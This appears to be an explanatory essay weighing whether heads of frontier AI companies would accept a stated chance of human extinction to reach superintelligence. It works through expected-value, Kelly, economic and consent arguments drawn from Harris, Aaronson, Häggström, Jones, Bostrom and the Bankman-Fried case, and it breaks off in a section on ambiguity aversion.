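# Would the Leaders of Frontier AI Companies Accept a Small Chance of Human Extinction to Reach Superintelligence?

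## What the button question asks

The button question is whether the head of a frontier AI company, a firm that trains the most capable general AI models, would press a hypothetical button that brings superintelligence along with a stated chance that every human dies. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Not pressing the button leaves things as they are.

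Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, says that one person in roughly that position has answered. Harris told the story on the podcast *The Diary Of A CEO* on 27 November 2025. In the transcript, The Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), Harris attributes the answer to "one of the co-founders of one of the most powerful of these companies". The gamble was a 20% chance that everybody dies against an 80% chance of utopia. The co-founder replied, in Harris's telling: "Well, I would clearly accelerate and go for the utopia." (Harris stumbles over the odds at first, saying "an 80% or 20% chance that everybody dies", but the rest of the passage settles it at 20%.)

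This is thin evidence. Harris named nobody, and his wording leaves it unclear whether he heard the remark from the co-founder or through a go-between, so the public has it second-hand at best. The podcast's host, Steven Bartlett, answered that a friend had told him almost the same thing about a conversation with the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world". That corroborates Harris's account if there were two conversations, but both accounts may come from the same one. Bartlett was struck by how blasé the remark was, and Harris agreed that it had been matter-of-fact. But someone might talk that way out of a settled view or while casually answering a hypothetical question with no consequences. Harris also campaigns for limits on AI and told the story to alarm people, which is some reason not to rely on the exact words, though not a reason to think he invented it.

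The word "accelerate" matters because a person can only accelerate something already under way. The co-founder may therefore have been talking about a race with other companies rather than a button that nobody else can press. By April 2026 Harris was making a larger claim, telling the podcaster Sam Harris in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026) that the leaders "subconsciously have pre-accepted this kind of end of the world". That is a theory about what other people think, and an anonymous anecdote is not enough evidence for it. As far as the public record shows, no named head of a frontier AI company has answered the exact question.

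### The companies and their leaders

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later founded xAI, which makes Grok. All four are co-founders, but so are many of their present and former colleagues (Anthropic alone has seven co-founders), so Harris's description doesn't establish that the person is a chief executive, let alone which one.

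### Earlier versions

The suspicion that somebody in the industry might accept extinction is older than Harris's story. In the mid-2010s Google co-founder Larry Page fell out with Musk over the future of AI. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing against building superintelligence, presents this as a quarrel over whether human extinction was acceptable, but the exchange it reproduces is less clear. Page predicted that humans would merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete, with the best winning. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page insisted on pursuing his utopia. Neither man gave any numbers. Page may have thought Musk was wrong about the danger, or he may have thought that a world of successor minds would be no great loss, and only the second view amounts to accepting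 extinction.

Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin put a number on the risk in a 2023 television interview with Lester Holt. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. According to a summary of the interview, *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, Raskin asked Holt to imagine boarding a plane when half of its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone, and Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!" Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) used a similar comparison in September 2026, in which Boeing's head of safety warns passengers before takeoff of a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

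The aeroplane comparison shows how large a 10% risk is, but it is a poor model of the leader's choice. It makes the listener a passenger who gets nothing for the risk except a flight. Holt could also refuse to board, which nobody can do if the plane is the whole world. Harris's story of November 2025 is a closer model because it combines stated odds with an enormous prize and presents the choice to someone with some power to act on it.

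### Superintelligence, extinction and p(doom)

Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the term has no one standard definition. He defines it as a system better than any human at every cognitive task, and probably better than all humans combined. A lower threshold would reduce both the possible benefit and the danger. An AI that merely matches a good scientist might speed up medicine without being able to cure every disease or overpower everyone.

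Extinction means the death of every human being. A war or an engineered plague that killed 90% of people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be extinction, because some 800 million people would survive. Losing control to AI systems is not necessarily extinction either, since people might live on for a long time with no say over what happens. In May 2023 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". By signing, they publicly acknowledged extinction as a risk to take seriously. The statement gives no probability of extinction and does not commit its signatories to stopping AI development.

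A person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster is usually called their p(doom). According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. So a p(doom) can't be used directly as the button's odds of extinction. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% who thinks a quarter of those disasters would kill everyone puts the chance of extinction at 5%.

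Many estimates can also mislead in the other direction, understating the risk of pressing the button, because they cover a period in which superintelligence might never arrive, whereas pressing the button guarantees it. Someone who puts the chance of AI-caused extinction this century at 10%, and the chance of superintelligence this century at 50%, should put the risk from pressing at about 20%, if only superintelligence could cause extinction. A p(doom) also doesn't show how much risk a person would choose to take, because it is only their estimate of how likely the outcome is.

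### The five parts of the button

A usable version of the question has to fix five things. Harris's account settles some of them and leaves the others to the listener.

| Part | The button, stated exactly | Harris's account |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | A stated probability that every human being dies | 20% |
| The prize | Superintelligence, with its benefits spelled out | "Utopia", not described |
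| If nobody presses | Things stay as they are, without superintelligence | Not stated |
| Who else can press | Nobody | Not stated, though Harris describes a race |
| Who bears the risk | Everyone alive, whether or not they agree | Everybody |

A sensible person can change their answer when any one of these changes, without any change in character or values.

One part of the question is the chance of extinction. With about eight billion people alive, a 20% chance means 1.6 billion expected deaths, a 1% chance means 80 million, and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. (These are averages over a gamble in which either everyone dies or nobody does, and they exclude people who would otherwise have been born later.) Many people would refuse at 20% and press the button at one in a million. The highest chance at which a person would still press is that person's acceptable probability, and it depends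 on how the other four parts are filled in. It also matters whether the figure is reliable. The button question specifies the odds, but inside an AI lab, as Axios notes, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

"Utopia" could mean a cure for every disease and an end to ageing, or just faster economic growth, which is a much smaller prize. Harris's 80/20 split also leaves out bad futures that everyone survives, such as a dictatorship or a world where most people are poor and powerless. In March 2026, Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, raised the worry with Harris that the "positive infinity is for a tiny fraction of humanity" and the negative infinity is for everyone else (*TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript*, 2026). Harris added that the upsides, if they come, don't prevent the downsides, since an AI that cures cancer does nothing to stop another AI from going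 rogue. If that's right, people could get the cures and still lose everything a few years later, so the real situation is worse than the button question implies, where reaching utopia means the danger has passed.

The answer also depends on what would happen if nobody pressed the button. If superintelligence would otherwise never come, refusing means giving up its benefits permanently. If ten more years of research would cut the risk from 20% to 2%, pressing today would bring utopia ten years sooner but add 18 percentage points of extinction risk, and even someone who wanted utopia very much could think that a terrible choice. Dangers unrelated to AI matter too. Someone who believed that nuclear war and pandemics carried a 15% chance of ending humanity, and that superintelligence would remove that risk, would see a 20% button as adding only five percentage points.

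Some people may be using their own expected death as the baseline. On the Bartlett podcast Harris read out a friend's summary of interviews with people at the top of AI companies: "They feel they'll die either way, so they prefer to light it". For a sixty-year-old who expects to die of old age, extinction would bring death sooner, but utopia might prevent it. The argument has some force for that person, much less for a six-year-old, and none for the species, because ageing does not threaten humanity with extinction.

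The presence of rivals affects the calculation more than anything else. Suppose a competitor is certain to press a button with a 30% chance of extinction unless someone else presses first. Pressing a button with a 20% chance would then lower the risk to everyone, so someone might press it even if they would never do so without a rival. Bartlett says a billionaire friend told him privately that some of the people running these companies put the chance of disaster well above 5% but feel caught in a race. If the unnamed co-founder had that race in mind, we can infer little from "accelerate" about whether he would press if he were the only one who could.

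The last part of the question is who bears the risk, and this is what angers Harris most. He told Bartlett that the public had never agreed to let "six people make that decision" for all eight billion. An employee leaving Anthropic in September 2026 made the same complaint, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* used those words in its headline.

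On the Substack of Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, a reader doubted that most people would refuse a 1% risk of extinction if the gain were good lives of 1,000 years for everyone now living and everyone to come. Haggstrom replied that ordinary people, in his experience, would find such a calculation crazy, and that somebody should at least ask their permission first. He conceded that his evidence was anecdotal, and the reader suggested running a study.

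Haggstrom's point about permission holds even if the reader is right about the public. A leader could think the gamble worth taking and still believe that no one person should decide to take it. If the world voted on whether to press the button, that leader might follow the result, even though the odds would be the same either way. A vote wouldn't settle everything, because people who were outvoted would also die if the gamble failed, and young children and later generations couldn't vote.

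### Stop buttons and private gambles

A week after the Harris episode, on 4 December 2025, Bartlett interviewed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. One chapter of that episode, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), is titled "Would You Press a Button to Stop AI Forever?" Refusing to press that button doesn't imply accepting the 20% gamble, because stopping AI forever would also rule out later, safer routes to superintelligence and take away the useful systems people already have. Someone could refuse both because they expect researchers to make AI safe eventually. Altman has talked about a stop button too. The Economist titled an interview with him *Sam Altman: there's no "magic red button" to stop AI*, but that title is about whether anyone could halt AI and doesn't show what Altman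 would do with a button that started it.

The button question can also be confused with a gamble on one's own life. Patients accept operations with a one-in-five risk of death when the alternative is bad enough, and few people would call them reckless. A leader who says "I'd take those odds" may mean only that they would accept such a risk for themselves. Suppose each of eight billion people had a private button with a separate 20% chance of killing them, and all of them pressed. About 1.6 billion would die, and some 6.4 billion would live to enjoy the prize and have children. One shared button with the same odds gives each person the same chance of dying and the same expected number of deaths, but it has a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of killing no one.

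## How large a chance could seem worth taking

The simplest way to calculate what chance of extinction could seem worth taking is to compare the expected values of pressing the button and not pressing it. Suppose extinction is worth 0, today's world is worth 1, and success is worth 1 + G, where G is how much better the world becomes. If p is the chance of extinction, pressing has an expected value of (1 − p)(1 + G), and not pressing has a value of 1. Pressing therefore has the higher expected value whenever p is below G/(1 + G).

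| Improvement if it works (G) | Break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1% better than today | about 1% |
| 25% better | 20% |
| Twice as good | 50% |
| Ten times as good | 90% |

By this arithmetic, the 20% gamble in Harris's story breaks even if success is 25% better than the present, a small improvement for something called utopia. A world twice as good would justify a nearly 50% chance of extinction. So someone who accepts such odds may have calculated correctly, having given G a large value and judged the gamble by its average outcome.

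But G is a strange number to estimate. On this scale, "25% better" means that success would be a quarter as good as extinction would be bad. Many people would say that a world without disease would be twice as good as ours. Fewer have considered whether ending disease would be as large a gain as everyone's death would be a loss, which is what "twice as good" means here.

The acceptable probability also depends on how much of the future is counted in the 1. If humanity could reach the same utopia more safely a century later, and then enjoy it for 10,000 years, pressing now adds at most 100 years to 10,000. G is then about 1%, and so is the acceptable probability, however good the utopia is.

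The limit is higher if the world is already dangerous. If humanity has a chance q of going extinct without AI, and success would remove that danger, leaving things alone is worth only 1 − q and the limit rises to (G + q)/(1 + G). Someone who puts q at 15%, because of nuclear war and pandemics, should press a button with a 20% chance of extinction if they think success would be just over 6% better than today. If they think it would be 25% better, their limit is 32%. Anyone certain that the world is doomed without superintelligence should press at any risk below 100%. But q should include only the danger that superintelligence would remove, and people who want to press have a motive to overestimate it.

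### Aaronson's 2%

In February 2023, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, introduced the "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* It is the highest chance of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those have answers. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

His reason was curiosity about the true quantum theory of gravity and about why there is anything at all. By the break-even formula, his 2% implies that he valued that knowledge at about 2% of everything we have now. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction comes to 160 million expected deaths.

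Some readers mistook the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger, which he had not yet given. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%. He thought it about as likely, or more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity. He also thought the coming century's risk of existential catastrophe had been well above 2% before AI came along. On balance he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

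Aaronson's second argument relies on q, whereas his first relied on G. The mathematician Olle Häggström attributes the second to him in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), explaining the 2% by the hope that AI will save us from other threats. That explanation fits Aaronson's follow-up better than his original definition. The difference matters because a person can hold one reason without the other. For example, someone indifferent to quantum gravity might still accept the risk in the hope of escaping nuclear war.

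Aaronson has since changed his view of the danger. Writing about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he conceded that those who had warned of AI doom saw further ahead than he did, and that the least he could do was update. His estimate of the risk and the limit he would accept had both been near 2%, so a small increase in the estimate could turn "proceed" into "stop".

Häggström has several objections to using such a number, and the first concerns expected deaths. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he thinks deserves serious weight. He doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to notorious puzzles such as Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because of a small chance of infinite reward. That doubt does little to defend a 2% gamble, since 2% is not a tiny probability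 and people buy insurance against much less likely events.

Counting future generations makes the expected losses far larger. Using a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of 10 million billion future people on Earth, Häggström gets 10 billion expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk. He calls this argument an impractical detour, since the threat to people now alive is reason enough to act. But if success improved all present and future lives in the same proportion, counting future people would multiply the gains and losses equally and leave the break-even chance of extinction unchanged. Counting them lowers that chance when the benefits go mainly to people alive today, or when later generations would have become rich and healthy anyway.

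The strongest objection is that the risk is repeated. Häggström points out that if a 2% chance of extinction is acceptable for releasing GPT-5, it is presumably also acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7, and each new Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The chance of surviving 35 releases at 2% each is 0.98^35, or about 49%. The chance of extinction is therefore about 51%, even though nobody accepted more than 2% at any one release.

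This sum assumes that the risk from each release is independent. If the releases share one underlying danger, so that surviving the first shows that the next few are probably safe too, the total is lower. More capable models could make it higher. In either case, a limit on risk has to cover all the steps to superintelligence. Someone who would accept a 2% total chance of extinction to get there, and who expects 35 risky steps on the way, can accept about 0.06% per step.

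### Never betting everything

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected to going by averages at all, and used a gambling rule to explain why. John Kelly, a Bell Labs researcher, worked out the rule in the 1950s. It gives the share of their money a gambler should stake on a favourable bet that they can keep repeating. For an even-money bet with a chance w of winning, the share is 2w − 1, so a gambler with a 60% chance of winning each coin toss should stake a fifth of what they have each time.

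After ten tosses, the gamblers who stake everything each time have, on average, about six times what they started with. But all that money belongs to the 0.6% who won every toss, and the rest have nothing. The Kelly gamblers have a lower average, but none is ruined. Alexander concluded that you should never stake everything on one bet, even a great one, and that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is staking everything. He was otherwise enthusiastic about technology, which he called a great bet.

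Several of his readers objected, pointing out that Kelly's rule maximises the average *logarithm* of wealth, which amounts to assuming that each doubling is worth as much as the last. If a second Earth were worth as much as the first, betting everything would be correct by definition. Kelly's mathematics doesn't prove that valuing a second Earth this way is wrong, only what happens to people who repeatedly act on that valuation.

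The rule is also too strict to apply literally. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a Kelly gambler refuses any chance of losing everything, however small. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe (a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War), and nobody thinks we should stay indoors for that reason.

Another reader thought Alexander had the lesson backwards, because Kelly's rule allows any number of small bets and AI research consists of a million separate projects. Developers can try one, see how it goes and then try a bigger one. That works while a failed project only loses money or causes a limited accident, but not once a project's failure would kill everyone, because that project stakes everything, however small its budget.

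A third objection was that refusing also stakes everything on one decision. This has some merit for the button as stated, where refusing means never having superintelligence. In practice, people who decline today can change their minds next year, while extinction can't be reversed.

### Growth against extinction

So far, G has been whatever number a person chooses. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to derive it from the way economists usually value money and life. He imagined an AI that raises the growth of consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year but might end humanity.

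In his first version, each year the AI runs brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The best policy is to run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, which is the ratio of growth to risk, and then switch it off.

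How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing can't rise above a certain level, however rich people get.

With logarithmic utility and a 1% annual risk of extinction, society in Jones's model should run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three total chance of extinction. With γ at 2, society should run it for four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% total chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, society should never switch the AI on, at every value of γ Jones tried. He says he made up both annual risk figures.

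Jones's second version is almost the same as pressing the button. Society switches the AI on once, and either everyone dies immediately, with some probability, or the benefits follow. Jones calculates the highest acceptable probability of extinction for 10% growth and for a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite overnight. He considers each case with and without a halving of the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

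| How fast extra wealth loses its value | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01, almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The 7.1% is the most surprising entry, because it implies that people would turn down infinite wealth over a risk of 8%. With γ at 2 and Jones's value of life, the average American's utility is already 6 on a scale with a ceiling of 7. Infinite wealth would add only one point, which gives a limit of one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would carry people towards the ceiling anyway, and that halves the limit to 7.1%. With purely logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, so infinite wealth is worth any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that result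 unappealing, as do most people who encounter it.

Kelly and Jones both use logarithms but reach opposite answers, mainly because they value the worst outcome differently. Kelly's gambler treats ruin as infinitely bad. Jones gives death a value of zero and the average American life a value of six, so extinction is a finite loss that enough wealth can outweigh.

Longer life can justify a larger risk than wealth can, because its value doesn't run into the same ceiling. Jones writes that deaths avoided and deaths risked are "in the same units". At a γ of 2 or 3, a 20% chance of extinction is far too high if superintelligence only makes people rich, but acceptable if it also doubles their lifespans. An AI executive who sincerely expects the end of ageing could therefore accept Harris's odds on fairly conventional economic assumptions. One who expects only an economic boom could accept them only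 if each further doubling of wealth were worth nearly as much as the last.

Jones also notes that rich people should be less willing to gamble than poor people, since they have less to gain from more consumption. On this model, the prospect of more money should tempt the heads of the AI companies less than almost anyone else. If any of them would take the gamble, it is probably for something else, such as a longer life or a place in history.

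Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the largest acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether superintelligence lengthens lives. If it doesn't, the limit falls towards zero, because people would be risking an endless future for a bounded gain. Jones gets limits above 90% when lives do lengthen, because every later generation benefits too. As a check, he gives a simpler case in which a fixed number of people are born each year, so doubling their lifespans doubles the population. A utilitarian who counts total wellbeing would accept a risk of up to 50% for that.

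Two of Jones's caveats are serious. In his model, the planner cannot wait while researchers make the AI safer. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same odds. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and by their standards all of these limits are too high.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks.

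### Surgery for a fatal condition

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a respectable subject, so his recent calculations surprised people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for ageing, a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He answers those who warn that if anyone builds it, everyone dies by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people already die every day.

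Bostrom points out that q in the formula is 100% for any individual. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Pressing therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, or p is below 97%. Even if success added only 20 years, pressing would raise life expectancy for any p below a third.

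The 97% limit assumes that the thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first. Bostrom doubts that people see it that way, since few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot. But when the simple calculation includes the mild risk aversion that he takes from health economics, the limit falls only to about 93%, because the life to be gained is 35 times as long as the life at risk.

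Most of the paper is about *when* to press, which the button question leaves out. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. Under a wide range of assumptions, the best delay in Bostrom's models is months or a few years. He argues that the best time to pause is after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then study the system itself and safety work should go quickly for a while. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes.

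These models make short delays look too expensive. They assume that people die at a constant rate, which for 40 remaining years means one person in 40 each year, or 2.5%. Bostrom's own 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, which is under 0.8% of eight billion. (Most people alive are far from old age, so their deaths come later.)

Using the real death rate instead of Bostrom's constant one can reverse the answer. In the earlier case, where ten years of research would cut the risk from 20% to 2%, pressing now gives each person alive an 80% chance of reaching utopia. If people died at Bostrom's rate during the wait, only 76% of them would reach it, so pressing now would be better than waiting the full ten years. At the real death rate, about 90% would reach it, so waiting is clearly better. Even someone who cares only about saving as many living people as possible should therefore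 be willing to wait a good while for a lower risk.

Bostrom grants that the best date for superintelligence differs from person to person. An 85-year-old may have no later chance, whereas a child can wait two decades for better odds and still get nearly all of the benefit. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from haste. Bostrom takes this as a reason to go faster, if society gives extra weight to the worst off. It is equally a reason to doubt that one patient's decision about surgery is a good model for a choice affecting eight billion people, both sick and healthy.

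In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is dismayed that Bostrom, who has spent his career arguing that future generations matter enormously, leaves out everyone not yet born. This omission is the main weakness in the argument that we will all die anyway, because the chance that humanity will die out anyway is nowhere near 100%. Häggström adds that living people care about what comes after them, so leaving out future generations also ignores what people alive today want. Bostrom does discuss caring for others, but only those already alive.

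Average life expectancy also leaves out how deaths and extra years are distributed. A treatment that was certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would call it medicine. The button kills everyone or no one, which is fairer but worse for the species, yet the two schemes are equal in Bostrom's simplest calculation.

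A critic on the forum LessWrong complained that the calculation had almost no bearing on policy and that people would cite it as a case for acceleration anyway. Bostrom partly agreed. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a better view. This is a fair defence of the paper, but the 97% applies only under that narrow standard, and it would be wrong to quote it as the risk Bostrom thinks humanity ought to run.

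### Double or nothing

One well-known founder, though not of an AI company, publicly went along with a bet of this kind. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was then making billions with the stated aim of giving most of it away. Bankman-Fried described himself as a fairly pure utilitarian and felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be neutral about risk to the welfare of society as a whole.

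In the transcript of *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, from Conversations with Tyler, Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing. Bankman-Fried questioned whether the two Earths would interact and how anyone could know the odds were real, then agreed to consider the pure hypothetical. He never quite said "yes", but when Cowen suggested that he would end up with nothing, he replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." The St. Petersburg paradox is a puzzle about a game whose average payout is infinite, although hardly anyone would pay much to play it.

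By the break-even formula, Bankman-Fried was right to play once, because doubling the world justifies a risk of up to 50% and the risk was 49%. The average gain is 2% a round, so after ten rounds the expected value is about 1.22 Earths. That average combines a one-in-840 chance of having 1,024 Earths with a near-certainty of having none. Bankman-Fried would be in the same position as Alexander's all-in gambler, but with the planet at stake. He anticipated this objection, and it did not change his mind.

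Bankman-Fried would have put little weight on Bostrom's argument, which counts only people alive now. In the same interview, he said life extension didn't much compel him because it is cheaper to create new people than to keep existing ones alive. Two people could therefore press the same button at nearly the same odds for opposite reasons, so we can't infer much about someone's values from their willingness to press it.

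FTX collapsed later in 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he had told her much the same thing in private. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), she said he would happily flip a coin if tails destroyed the world, as long as heads made it twice as good. Judge Lewis Kaplan brought up the coin when he sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024. Blockworks' *SBF's ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence* quotes Kaplan describing "a man willing to flip a coin" over whether life and civilisation on Earth survived, if the odds were imperceptibly better than even. According to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024), the judge called this way of thinking a leitmotif of his judgement of the whole case.

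Kaplan thought that Bankman-Fried had run his companies the same way, weighing the chance of getting caught against the size of the gains. This is only one case, and many people who endorse reckless hypothetical bets never steal anything. But it shows that someone with real power can take such a bet seriously. Bankman-Fried had billions of dollars, a reputation for generosity and a theory that implied he should take the bet, and he calmly defended taking it to an interviewer who was plainly trying to talk him out of it.

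### Gambling for other people

Kaplan objected that the money wasn't Bankman-Fried's to use. The same objection applies to the coin flip, and would even if the odds were excellent. Someone risking only their own life can consider their own fears, debts and children, but someone risking eight billion lives has to choose one attitude to risk for everyone. The obvious danger is that they will choose their own attitude.

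Häggström illustrates the problem of consent with a taxi driver who reaches a rising drawbridge and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The family says no. The driver did ask them, but Sam Altman has not asked most of the people whose lives a new model might put at risk. Bostrom's comparison to surgery also leaves out consent. Surgeons need the patient's agreement, and a patient who would rather live out their remaining months can refuse the operation, but nobody can opt out of the risk once someone else presses the button.

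Aaronson answers that nobody gave earlier inventors the right to unleash the printing press, electricity or the car, and most of us are glad they went ahead. That is a reasonable defence of chatbots but a much weaker defence of the button. People who disliked the printing press could argue, pass laws and adapt, and their grandchildren could judge the result, but nobody would be left to do any of this after extinction.

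Häggström considers giving everyone a veto but rejects the idea, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Any large project affects people who object to it, so a rule that lets each of them stop it would stop nearly everything, including much of the progress that made the world richer. One unreasonable person among eight billion could block a project. But in Hansson's view, anything weaker than a veto doesn't count as informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

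A deeper problem with the veto is that refusing to press also imposes consequences on people who never agreed to them. A woman dying of a disease that superintelligence might have cured could say that nobody asked her before deciding to wait. If both choices need unanimous consent, neither is allowed, yet one of them has to happen. The veto can decide between them only if waiting is exempt, and that exemption has to be justified. There are decent arguments for it, above all that waiting leaves most people alive to reconsider, but they depend on reversibility and harm rather than consent.

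Häggström would accept collective agreement, either through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand or, as he puts it in *Full speed ahead!*, through the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. No institution could hold a worldwide vote, but the standard still has some force without one, because a company head who goes ahead despite thinking the public would refuse the gamble can no longer claim to be acting as the public's surgeon.

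## Known odds and unknown odds

The button comes with stated odds, unlike real AI development. Häggström concedes that his taxi driver comparison differs from AI development in the same way, since the family in the taxi knows the risk of the jump but no reliable estimate exists for the release of a new AI model. He thinks this uncertainty gives developers more reason for restraint, and that they should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release anything. But people don't always become more careful when the odds are unknown.

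In 1921, the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure, such as those of dice or house fires, and "uncertainty" for cases where no precise probability is available. *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (Fox and Tversky, 2000) notes that entrepreneurs earn their living by dealing with uncertainty. If anyone could calculate a new business's odds of success, banks and insurers would price the risk and the founder would earn no special profit. So acting without reliable odds is an ordinary part of a founder's job. But founders can learn from thousands of failed companies, and no such record exists for human extinction.

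### Ellsberg's two boxes

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg argued that people treat known and unknown odds differently. *Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991) describes the simplest version of his demonstration. One box holds 50 red balls and 50 green balls, and another holds 100 red and green balls in unknown proportion. You name a colour, draw a ball blindly from either box, and win $20 if the ball is that colour. Most people would rather draw from the 50/50 box, whichever colour they bet on.

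Someone who prefers the 50/50 box when betting on red seems to think the unknown box has less than a 50% chance of yielding red. But they also prefer the 50/50 box when betting on green, so they seem to think the chance of green is below 50% too. Every ball is red or green, so the two chances must add up to 100%, and no single probability fits both choices. If the person values the unknown box as though each colour had a 40% chance, the two chances add up to only 80%, and the missing 20% measures how much they dislike not knowing the odds.

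One rule that does fit is to judge each option by its worst plausible probability. Suppose you think the unknown box holds at least 30 balls of each colour. A bet on red then has a 30% to 70% chance of winning. Under the rule you use 30%, which makes the bet worth $6, and the same is true of a bet on green. A bet on either colour from the 50/50 box is worth $10, so you choose that box.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that there is no good reason to prefer the box with known odds. You can toss a coin to decide which colour to name, and your guess will then be right half the time whatever the unknown box contains, so that box is as good as the other one. Raiffa's trick works because the guesser can bet on either colour, whereas someone deciding whether to press the button has no opposite bet to take on extinction.

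### A risk between 0.1% and 20%

Suppose the head of an AI company believes that the chance of extinction is somewhere between 0.1% and 20%, and can't narrow it down. By the break-even formula, success would have to make the world only 0.1% better to justify the risk if the chance is 0.1%, but 25% better if it is 20%.

Now suppose this person expects success to make the world 15% better, which gives them a limit of about 13%. With the same hopes and evidence, they press if they treat every figure in the range as equally likely, because the average is about 10%, but refuse if they use the worst plausible figure, which is 20%.

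Under the worst-case rule, only evidence against the highest risk estimates could change the leader's answer. Research suggesting that the risk might be as low as one in a million would leave the top of the range at 20%, and the leader would still refuse. This makes the rule demanding, and it gives people an incentive to be selective about which estimates they count as plausible. A leader could lower the top of the range by dismissing the most worried researchers as cranks, without learning anything about AI.

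The rule does not always favour caution, because it applies to refusing as well as to pressing. Suppose that without superintelligence the chance of extinction from war and disease is between 5% and 25%, and that superintelligence would remove that danger. The worst plausible chance of extinction is then 25% for refusing and 20% for pressing. A leader who follows the rule would press, even if success made the world no better than it is today.

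### Betting on what you know

Heath and Tversky suspected that the unknown box bothers people because they feel ignorant of a fact somebody else could know, the proportion of red and green. If so, people should be happy to bet on vague odds in subjects they understand. Heath and Tversky tested this in a series of experiments.

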